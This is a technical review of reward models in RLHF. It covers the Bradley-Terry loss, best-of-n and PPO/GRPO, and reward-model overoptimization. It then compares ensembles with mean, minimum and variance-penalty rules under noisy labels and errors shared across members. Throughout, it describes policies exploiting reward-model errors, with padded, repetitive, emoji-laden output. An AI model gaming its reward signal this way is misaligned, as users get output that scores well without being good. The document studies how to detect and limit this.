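# Several Reward Models or One Regularized Reward Model: Cost, Data and Robustness to Noisy Labels

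## How a reward model is trained and why it fails under optimization

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges because training by trial and error needs far more judgments than people can supply. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports collecting 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, while each of its main training runs generated and scored about a million summaries. The language model that developers select or train for high scores is called the policy, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is vulnerable because every reward model makes mistakes, and pressure for high scores pushes the policy toward the responses that the reward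 model overrates.

Some tasks don't need a learned reward model. A program can check a mathematical answer against a known result or run unit tests on code, but according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) this works only where a verifiable ground truth exists. Elsewhere, researchers increasingly have a language model grade each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes systems that replace the automatic checker with such a judge. Learned reward models are still used for open-ended dialogue and summarization, the two tasks on which Huang, Xia and colleagues tested theirs in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). Some reward models also work like rubric-based judges. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter reward model that writes its own rubric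 and then scores one response at a time. A judge that only picks the better of two responses is awkward to train a policy on, because it doesn't score each response separately.

### From preference pairs to scores

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained ratings, so they asked annotators to pick the best of four responses. In most later work, annotators choose between two. Each of these choices yields a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt and a label marking the one the annotator preferred.

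The standard training loss rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each response a positive strength s, and suppose that each wins in proportion to its strength:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A reward model's score r can be negative, so let the strength be e^r. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

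where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 out of 100 annotators would choose A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training looks for the network parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Taking the logarithm of that probability, reversing the sign and averaging over the data gives the Bradley-Terry loss:

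loss = −average of log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Each training step widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and the pairs whose labels the model assigned the lowest probability have the largest effect. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Researchers therefore fix the zero point after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The network is usually an existing language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.

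### Two ways to use the score

The simpler method is best-of-n, which samples n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training, but it makes high-scoring responses more frequent, so it amounts to a new policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over responses from the new policy, of log(new probability / old probability).

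For best-of-n a short calculation gives its value. Rank all possible responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1. One random response lands anywhere on the scale with equal density, while the best of n has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

or 1.2 for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, in units called nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as earlier papers had it, an equality. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, no amount of selection can move it further than log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For long text the same response hardly ever comes up twice, and the formula is then close to the truth unless n is extremely large.

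Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters instead. The usual reward subtracts a KL penalty from the reward model's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy and π_init its frozen starting version. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_init. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training. Unlike the regularizers in later sections, which act on the reward model while it learns, this penalty acts on the policy.

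Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm for this step in the early work. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and another network, called the critic or value network, estimates the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus the expected score. PPO makes the tokens of a response more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, and limits how much each update can change the policy. In the summarization experiments, the critic and the reward model were each as large as the policy. PPO therefore uses four large networks, including the frozen starting policy.

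Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, runs the reward model on every one, and takes the group's own average as the expectation:

advantage of response i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss. It also drops the critic, which saves the memory of a network that is typically the size of the policy, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO instead estimates the baseline from the scores of a group of samples, and *OR Else* (2026) points out that the quality of this estimate depends on the size of the group and how varied its scores are. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO. Each sample needs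 a score from every reward model, so using several reward models increases the amount of scoring.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated this by training policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with different KL penalties, then asking people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores corresponded to worse summaries. Huang and colleagues list the usual symptoms in current systems: longer responses, more markdown formatting, emojis and certain stock phrases, none of which improves the answer.

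Tracing such a curve with human labelers is expensive because every point needs new labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a much cheaper method that most later experiments use. They replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It scored pairs of responses, and the response with the higher score was always labeled "preferred". They collected 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured the gold score along the way.

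The gold score rose and then fell along a regular curve. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain was

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β has nothing to do with the price in the KL penalty). For best-of-n the peak lies at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers fitted this form on data up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted an experiment with n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance at any size. The KL penalty helped less than one might expect: it stopped the policy earlier on the same curve and did not improve the curve, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

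Gao and colleagues' explanation of the two constants matters for any remedy. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for high noise. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. They expected most of the fall in the gold score to come instead from responses unlike any in the training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

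### What a gold model leaves out

The main limitation Gao and colleagues named is that their design uses a gold model in place of people, so it measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels. It does not measure the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which arises, for instance, when annotators choose an answer that merely looks right. They also warned that reward models may resemble one another. Gold and proxy were both GPT-3-type networks, and if both give too high a score to the same kind of bad response, the policy can exploit that error without the gold score dropping. The experiment would then understate the problem. The human-judged curve from 2020 is good evidence that the rise and fall is real, but it covers only one task and one early reward model, which is too little to confirm the exact shape.

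Later versions of the experiment kept the design but changed the model sizes and the labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and labels with and without artificial errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the best attainable gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. They leave tests with human preferences, and with actual policy training instead of reweighted samples, to future work.

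### Thin data and wrong labels

A reward model can fail because it has too little training data or because the data don't cover the responses it will have to score. Annotators compare responses from the starting policy or early versions of the trained policy, but further training makes the policy produce different responses. Ziegler and colleagues described this shift in 2019 and countered it by collecting new labels as the policy changed. Even on familiar material, a reward model can learn a crude rule, such as favoring longer text. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred an improved, shorter version of a summary to the original 76.4% of the time, while their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time.

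The labels can also be wrong, and adding more pairs of the same quality does not always fix that. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among annotators at 60 to 75% and reversed 25% of their labels to imitate it, a flip rate that other experiments have often used since. The bottom of that range needs a caveat, because one of their sources, Ziegler and colleagues, reports 60% for choices among four responses, where guessing gives 25%. On pairs, where guessing gives 50%, the summarization annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and 77.3% among a separate group who had supplied no training data. Annotators also disagree in newer data, such as *SocialArena* (2026), where three annotators chose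 among four labels and all agreed on 39% of items, against 6% by chance. Using language models as annotators does not remove the problem either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of them gave conflicting safety labels on 10 to 20% of samples.

Annotators' error rate can be estimated from how often they agree. If two annotators each make independent mistakes on 25% of the pairs, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of them. Under the same assumption, agreement of 72% corresponds to an error rate of about 17%. By this estimate, a 25% flip rate is a fairly harsh test.

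In another respect, random flips are a gentle form of noise. They hit obvious pairs as often as close calls and have no direction, whereas *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research finding that variation between annotators often has structure. If tired annotators all lean toward the more confident answer, their errors add up instead of cancelling. Aouad and colleagues instead drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels, but mostly on pairs with similar gold scores, where a mistake does little harm. Some pairs have no right answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, found preferences that were ill-defined or not universal even under a structured labeling protocol.

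A reward model's quality also depends partly on chance. Stiennon and colleagues trained between 3 and 10 reward models with different random seeds, because the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer affected the result, and kept only the best one. An ensemble keeps them all and combines their scores, so a response has to score well on several networks whose mistakes may differ. Coste and colleagues argued that fine-tuning a few copies of an existing model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. The alternative is to keep a single reward model and add a regularizer, a term in the training loss that discourages solutions likely to generalize badly. This avoids the extra networks, but the designer has to decide in advance what a bad solution looks like.

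## Training several reward models and combining their scores

Most ensembles of reward models start from a single pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied the model's weights, added a randomly initialized final layer with a single output, and fine-tuned the entire network on preference pairs. Repeating this with a new random seed produces another member. The members initially differ only in the last layer, but fine-tuning changes every layer, so they end up differing throughout.

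Coste and colleagues used nearly the same recipe with Pythia, a family of open language models. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 instructions with model answers, then attached the new final layer, or scoring head, and trained five reward models for five passes each over the same preference pairs. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the head's starting values and the order of the pairs. Models trained this way form a fine-tune ensemble. In a pretrain ensemble, the members start from separately pretrained models, which makes them more diverse but takes much more compute.

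Changing only the seed can produce a usefully different reward model, because the preference data don't determine every score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring heads on one small Gemma model, all trained on the same data, whose scores for the same response had variances of 3 to 14. A developer also can't simply pick out the good ensemble member beforehand. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the member that predicted held-out preferences worst did not lead to overoptimization, while others that predicted them better did.

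### All the data or a random part of it

Members would differ more if each were trained on different preference pairs. The classic way to do this is bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, which trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset. Some examples are drawn several times and others never, so each member is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

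For neural networks, losing data through bagging usually does more harm than the added diversity makes up for. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that bagged ensembles of image classifiers beat single networks, but by less than ensembles whose members all trained on the full data from different random starting values. Bagging also made results worse in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which popularized the second kind of ensemble, and in every experiment of *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024). Coste and colleagues accordingly trained every member on all the pairs.

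There is less evidence from reward models themselves. For each ensemble member, Gleave and Irving gave every pair a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member trained on a random half of the data. They then measured how well disagreement between members predicted the ensemble's errors. For a 117-million-parameter model, the correlation tended to be higher with random halves than with all the data, but the error bars overlapped. The correlation was weak either way, reaching at most 0.36 in any of their configurations.

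Some designs still give each reward model different data. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models, each on 90% of the data, which reduces accuracy only slightly but adds little diversity. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, assigns training batches to its reward models in turn, so each learns from a different part of the data stream.

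Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, went further and trained each member on a separate slice of the data. The members are policies rather than reward models, because Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits a policy to preference pairs without training a reward model first. The policy's probabilities then imply a score for each response. With a single policy, the win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped. Two members were enough to stop the drop for two 7-billion-parameter models, and three were enough for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding more members made the two 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member had less data. The paper's theory also supports using the smallest number of members that makes the combined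 score reliably cautious.

Training every reward model in an ensemble on all the data is a sensible default, though the evidence for it comes mostly from image classification. Someone with far more preference pairs than each model needs would lose little by splitting them among the models.

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

At scoring time every member scores the same response, and an aggregation rule turns the k scores into one. Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

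- mean: m = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k
- minimum: the smallest of r₁, …, r_k
- variance penalty: m − λ · [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²] / k

They call the minimum worst-case optimization and the variance penalty uncertainty-weighted optimization. The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement costs.

Suppose five reward models score response A at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and response B at 3.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The first model scores B far higher than the others do. B therefore has the higher mean, 1.1 to 1.0, but A has the higher minimum, 0.9 to 0.5. The variance is 0.004 for A and 0.908 for B. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, gives A 0.998 and B about 0.65, so A also ranks higher under this rule.

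Averaging shrinks the first member's error to a fifth of its size, but the policy can offset this by finding responses that this member overrates even more. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. However, one member's low score is then enough to give a good response a low combined score. If a response C scores 3.0 with four members and 0.5 with the fifth, the minimum ranks it below A. Its mean is 2.5 and its variance is 1.0, so under the variance penalty it scores 2.0, well above A.

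The result can depend on λ, the weight of the variance penalty. In the example, B still wins if λ is below about 0.11. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem, because the standard deviation only doubles. *OneTrans-GSR* and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) both use that version, and *Helping or Herding?* also tries the median.

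### Why members need a common zero for each prompt

All of this assumes that a score of 1.0 means the same thing for every member, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a member's scores could all be 5 higher on one prompt and 2 lower on another without changing the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues write the shifted score as r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Shifting all of a member's scores by a single amount, as in the summarization work of 2020, cannot remove these differences between prompts.

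With a single reward model, the constant doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt. Averaging the members' scores is also safe, because their constants average to a single number that is added to every response's score for that prompt. Under the other rules, the constants can change which response wins. In the earlier example, lowering both of the first member's scores by 3 gives −2.0 for A and 0.0 for B. This member still scores B 2 points above A, so no member's preference has changed.

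| Rule | Original scores | First member's scores lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | B wins, 1.1 to 1.0 | B wins, 0.5 to 0.4 |
| Minimum | A wins, 0.9 to 0.5 | B wins, 0.0 to −2.0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | A wins, 0.998 to 0.646 | B wins, 0.466 to −0.322 |

Under the minimum, the combined score is now always that of the member with the lowest constant. The median fails in a similar way. If we add 10 to the scores of two of the other members and subtract 10 from the scores of the remaining two, the median is always the first member's score, regardless of how the other four score the two responses.

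The variance penalty fails because the constants change each response's variance by a different amount, which can change the ranking. The new variance is the old variance, plus the variance of the constants, plus twice the covariance between scores and constants, and this covariance differs from response to response. In the table, the shift of −3 cancels the first member's high score for B. B's variance falls from 0.908 to 0.068, while A's rises from 0.004 to 1.444, so B now looks safer even though it is the response the members actually disagreed about.

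Putting every model on a common overall scale does not solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the expected disagreement into a part from differences between the members' offsets for the prompt and a part from their errors on individual responses. Calibrating each model across all prompts can leave the first part in place. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had this problem when they used ensemble variance to choose which responses to label. Their scoring heads drifted apart by arbitrary constants, so they added a centering term to training so that the variance would reflect real uncertainty.

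Eisenstein and colleagues repair the loss itself. They penalize the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

loss = −average of log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + η · average of (r_preferred + r_rejected)²

with η a small positive number. (Their paper prints the plus sign in front of a quantity to be maximized, where it should be a minus.) To see why this works, describe each pair by its midpoint c and its gap g, so that the scores are c + g/2 and c − g/2. The first term depends only on g. The sum of the scores is 2c, so the penalty is 4ηc², which depends only on c and is smallest at zero. Training can therefore move the midpoint of every pair to zero without touching the gap that encodes the preference. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant and need no repair.

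Barla and colleagues take the minimum of the scores implied by several DPO policies. The same constant arises here because a policy's probabilities determine its implied scores only up to a term that depends on the prompt. They average each policy's implied scores over responses to the same prompt in the data slices it did not train on, and subtract that average from the policy's score.

Even with a common zero, the result depends on which responses define that zero. If A and B were themselves the training pair, the repair would shift the first member's scores to −1.0 for A and +1.0 for B. The other four members would score A between 0.15 and 0.3, and B at the negatives of those values. The minimum would select B, whose lowest score would be −0.3 compared with −1.0 for A, because the first member's preference for B is much stronger than any other member's preference for A. The variances of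 A and B would be equal, so the variance penalty would not affect the choice. A's original win depended on the members already agreeing that A deserves about 1.0. In practice, the training pairs set the zero, and the policy's new responses are measured against it.

### What five members achieved

Coste and colleagues ran what is still the most detailed test of the three rules in 2023. Their policy, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the pairs. They trained reward models on the correct labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped. The main results come from reward models with 44 million parameters. For comparison, they also optimized the policy against each of the five ensemble members separately and averaged the results.

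They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on an A100 data-center graphics processor. With correct labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over the single-model average. With 25% of the labels flipped, the gain was about 75%. Using the mean still led to overoptimization with flipped labels, as the gold score fell at large n, but the minimum and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 showed no decline.

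A 75% improvement in reward score is hard to interpret by itself because reward scores have no natural zero, but win rates are easier. With 25% of labels flipped, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above a single model's about 58% of the time on the same prompts, and the win rates of the three rules were within a point of one another. That advantage is solid but much less striking than a 75% improvement. The test with correct labels also provided little evidence about overoptimization, which Coste and colleagues found hard to produce with best-of-n unless they added noise.

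PPO put more optimization pressure on the reward models. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that the final score was lower. The mean was in between, doing best under flipped labels with a coefficient of 0.1. These results suggest that an ensemble and a KL penalty work differently. The ensemble lowers the reward for suspicious responses in particular, so the policy can move further from its starting point before it needs to be restrained.

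The size of the reward model changed the picture less than one might expect. These are the win rates against single models of the same size, with 25% of labels flipped:

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging the smallest reward models brought almost no improvement under PPO, since the ensemble's win rate against a single model was close to 50%. The PPO win rates vary by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model the ensemble is compared with. The gains at 1.3 billion parameters are more encouraging, because that reward model is nearly as large as the policy, and a method that helped only undersized reward models would be of little use. The ensembles kept their advantage when the researchers varied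 the amount of training data.

Coste and colleagues also measured the variance between ensemble members. Under PPO with correct labels, it nearly tripled when the policy optimized the mean, but grew only a little under the variance penalty. With flipped labels, the variance started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold under the mean and about 20% under the penalty, even with λ at only 0.1. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which a policy trained on the mean drifts toward responses that some members overrate and the penalty discourages that drift.

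The advantage remained when 35% of the labels were flipped and when PPO was extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and usually about as well as ensembles of five. Most reasonable values of λ worked.

In the sample answers, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model correctly named the closest airport to Seattle, but then repeated in sentence after sentence that it was a major hub. Policies trained on the ensemble's minimum score or with the variance penalty did not repeat themselves this way, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, when it is about 14 miles away. The ensemble removed the repetition, a symptom of overoptimization, but did not improve the small language model's knowledge.

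### Does the choice of rule matter?

Later comparisons found less difference between the rules for combining scores. Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on human preference labels, using T5 models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on summarization. In reinforcement learning, policies still overoptimized against some of the ensembles, partly because the models in each ensemble shared errors.

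The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at n = 64, or about 3.2 nats, so selection was much less likely to find a response that one member badly overrates. Their labels contained ordinary human disagreement rather than random flips on a quarter of all pairs. They also fixed the per-prompt constants. Coste and colleagues list no such correction in their training procedure, so some of the disagreement they penalized may have come from arbitrary offsets, although members that start from the same network may not drift far apart.

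Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining scores in 2026, using five evaluators and 32 candidate answers per question. The questions were grade-school math problems, so exact answers could replace the gold model. No rule was clearly better than the plain mean, which selected a correct answer on about 12 of 120 test problems. The other rules differed from it by at most three problems. This is a weak test because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, but the result fits the pattern. The mean seems good enough when selection is light. The case for a more cautious rule rests on the 2023 experiments, which had a harder setting with noisy labels and continued optimization of the policy against the scores.

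### When a variance penalty follows from a worst-case principle

Coste and colleagues proposed the minimum and the variance penalty as sensible ways to be careful, but did not derive them from a common principle. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) supplies one. It replaces the single score with a probability distribution p over the scores that a response might deserve. An ensemble approximates p by giving each member's score equal weight.

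Now imagine an adversary who may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but has to pay for the change. The price is a coefficient τ times the KL divergence of Q from p. The response receives the worst score the adversary can arrange, with the price added back:

worst-case score = minimum over Q of [average score under Q + τ · KL(Q ‖ p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero shows that the best Q is proportional to p(r) · e^(−r/τ). The adversary shifts weight toward low scores, and shifts more of it when τ is small. Substituting this Q back in gives a closed formula:

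worst-case score = −τ · log(average of e^(−r/τ) under p)

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/τ) is exp(−μ/τ + σ²/2τ²), and the formula becomes

worst-case score = μ − σ²/(2τ)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). The derivation is correct and also covers the other two rules. As τ grows, the adversary faces a larger penalty for changing the distribution, and the result approaches the mean. As τ shrinks toward zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the result approaches the minimum.

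The match with the variance penalty is exact only for normal distributions. For other shapes the formula has further terms, the first of which, κ₃/(6τ²), depends on skew (κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean). Response B's scores, for example, are skewed upward because one member is far above the rest. With τ = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, B's exact worst-case score is 0.82, while the variance penalty gives 0.65. A still wins with 0.998, but the penalty lowers B's score more than the worst-case principle requires. For λ above about 0.66, the penalty would put B's score below that of its lowest member. No adversary could produce that result, since a distribution over the members' scores cannot have an average below the smallest of them.

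Hahami and colleagues also propose a value for λ, but their argument for it is weaker. They set the adversary's coefficient τ equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, so λ = 1/(2β) and needs no tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and say they equate them for simplicity. With the β of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, this gives λ = 50. Response B would then score about −44, while the exact formula gives 0.52. Coste and colleagues used λ values of 0.1 and 0.5, which correspond to τ = 5 and τ = 1, or 500 and 100 times their β. The paper by Hahami and colleagues is theoretical and reports no training runs with the proposed value. For now, it is better to tune λ.

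In the same paper, uncertainty about the reward lowers the score only when an adversary is assumed. A Bayesian calculation that averages over the unknown reward, with no adversary, gives μ + σ²/(2β), so disagreement raises the score. Assuming an adversary is reasonable when a policy is optimized against a reward model, because training in effect searches for responses that score higher than they should. The assumption is less compelling for light selection among a few ordinary responses, which may be why the mean works so well there.

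The principle also requires a good estimate of the variance, which five members do not provide. According to Hahami and colleagues, a variance estimated from five scores is typically off by about 71% of its true value. They still recommend the variance formula over the exact one, because higher-order features such as skew are even harder to estimate from so few scores. Adding members would reduce this error, but it would not help when all of them overrate a response. If all five give a bad response a 3, the variance is zero, and the mean, the minimum and the worst-case score are all 3.

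## Why errors shared by all members survive

When all members make the same error, it remains in the combined score whichever rule is used to combine their scores, even if each member also makes errors of its own. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on how much of its members' error is shared.

### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose an ensemble has J members whose scores share a common zero and scale. A member's error is the difference between its score and the response's true quality. Suppose also that, across the responses to a prompt, each member's error has mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The correlation is 1 when all members make the same errors and 0 when their errors are independent.

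The variance of a sum is the total of all its variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by J, which divides its variance by J²:

variance of the average error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

As the number of members J grows, the 1/J term vanishes and the variance approaches ρσ². Five members with independent errors cut the variance to 0.2σ². At ρ = 0.5 they cut it only to 0.6σ², and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

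Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of members:

effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

An ensemble of J members whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ does as well as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) members with independent errors. For J = 5 and ρ = 0.5, this number is 1.67, and as J grows it approaches 1/ρ, which is 2. The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for respondents who resemble one another, such as neighbors.

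### How much error selection can exploit

The variance describes typical errors, but best-of-n favors extreme ones. Afrin and Shihab connected the two with a bound on how far the winning response is overrated on average. Let z be the error of the combined score and v its variance, and let the highest-scoring of K candidates win. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive number t, e^(t · largest error) is one of the K terms e^(tz), so it is at most their sum. If the errors are normally distributed, each term averages e^(t²v/2), and taking logarithms gives

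average largest error ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals

√(2v log K)

For 32 candidates the bound takes these values, in multiples of σ:

| Members | Effective number at ρ = 0.5 | Bound at ρ = 0.5 | Bound with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.28 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.04 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 0.83 |
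| Unlimited | 2 | 1.86 | 0 |

Sampling more candidates cancels this gain. Five members at ρ = 0.5 with about 320 candidates have the same bound as a single model with 32. Even an unlimited number of members would reach that bound at 1,024 candidates.

The bound can be well above the actual error. For 32 independent normal errors, the largest is 2.07σ on average. When Afrin and Shihab tested a single real reward model on 32 candidates, the average largest error was 1.16, while the bound was 2.22. The derivation also assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. This assumption is doubtful after heavy optimization, when the policy produces responses unlike any in the training data.

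Reinforcement learning can turn a moderate shared error into a large change in the policy. With a KL penalty of coefficient β, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and all five members overrate a response by 0.5. That response becomes e^5, or about 148, times too likely relative to a correctly scored one. If only one member overrates it by 0.5, the mean reward is 0.1 too high and the factor is about 2.7.

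Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, if an ensemble's members come from independent training runs, the true reward of its optimal policy approaches that of a policy trained on the average score of all possible members as the ensemble grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of members. If that average is wrong, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to one that exploits the mistake.

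### What disagreement cannot reveal

Disagreement between members seems like a natural warning sign, but it only picks up the errors they don't share. Write each member's error as c + u, where c is the same for all members and u is its own, and let all these parts be independent. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average variance between members = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared part c does not appear in the second line. The two quantities add up to σ², so among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with less disagreement has a less accurate average. With five members and σ² = 1, a correlation of 0.1 gives a disagreement of 0.72 and an average error with variance 0.28. A correlation of 0.9 gives a disagreement of 0.08 and a variance of 0.92. The variance penalty uses the fact that high disagreement about a response shows that some member is wrong, but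 low disagreement does not show that the members are right.

In 2022, Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between disagreement among ensemble members and error. This may be because all their members started from the same pretrained model.

Better statistical methods cannot correct errors shared by all members if they use only the members' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if a response's assumed true quality is raised by h and every member's assumed error is lowered by h, all the scores stay the same. For example, if five members give a response a 3, it may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 0 and all five may overrate it by 3. Telling these cases apart requires either outside information, such as a human judgment or an exact check of the answer, or an assumption about how the errors are structured.

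When the outside judge is another reward model, researchers estimate each member's error by subtracting the judge's score from the member's. Any mistake by the judge therefore enters every estimate and looks exactly like an error the members share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the average error was 0.625, but a judge whose own errors had a variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. Using two judges with independent errors solves this problem. Each gives a separate estimate of the members' errors, and the covariance between the two estimates excludes the judges' mistakes. In the simulation, this covariance was 0.62.

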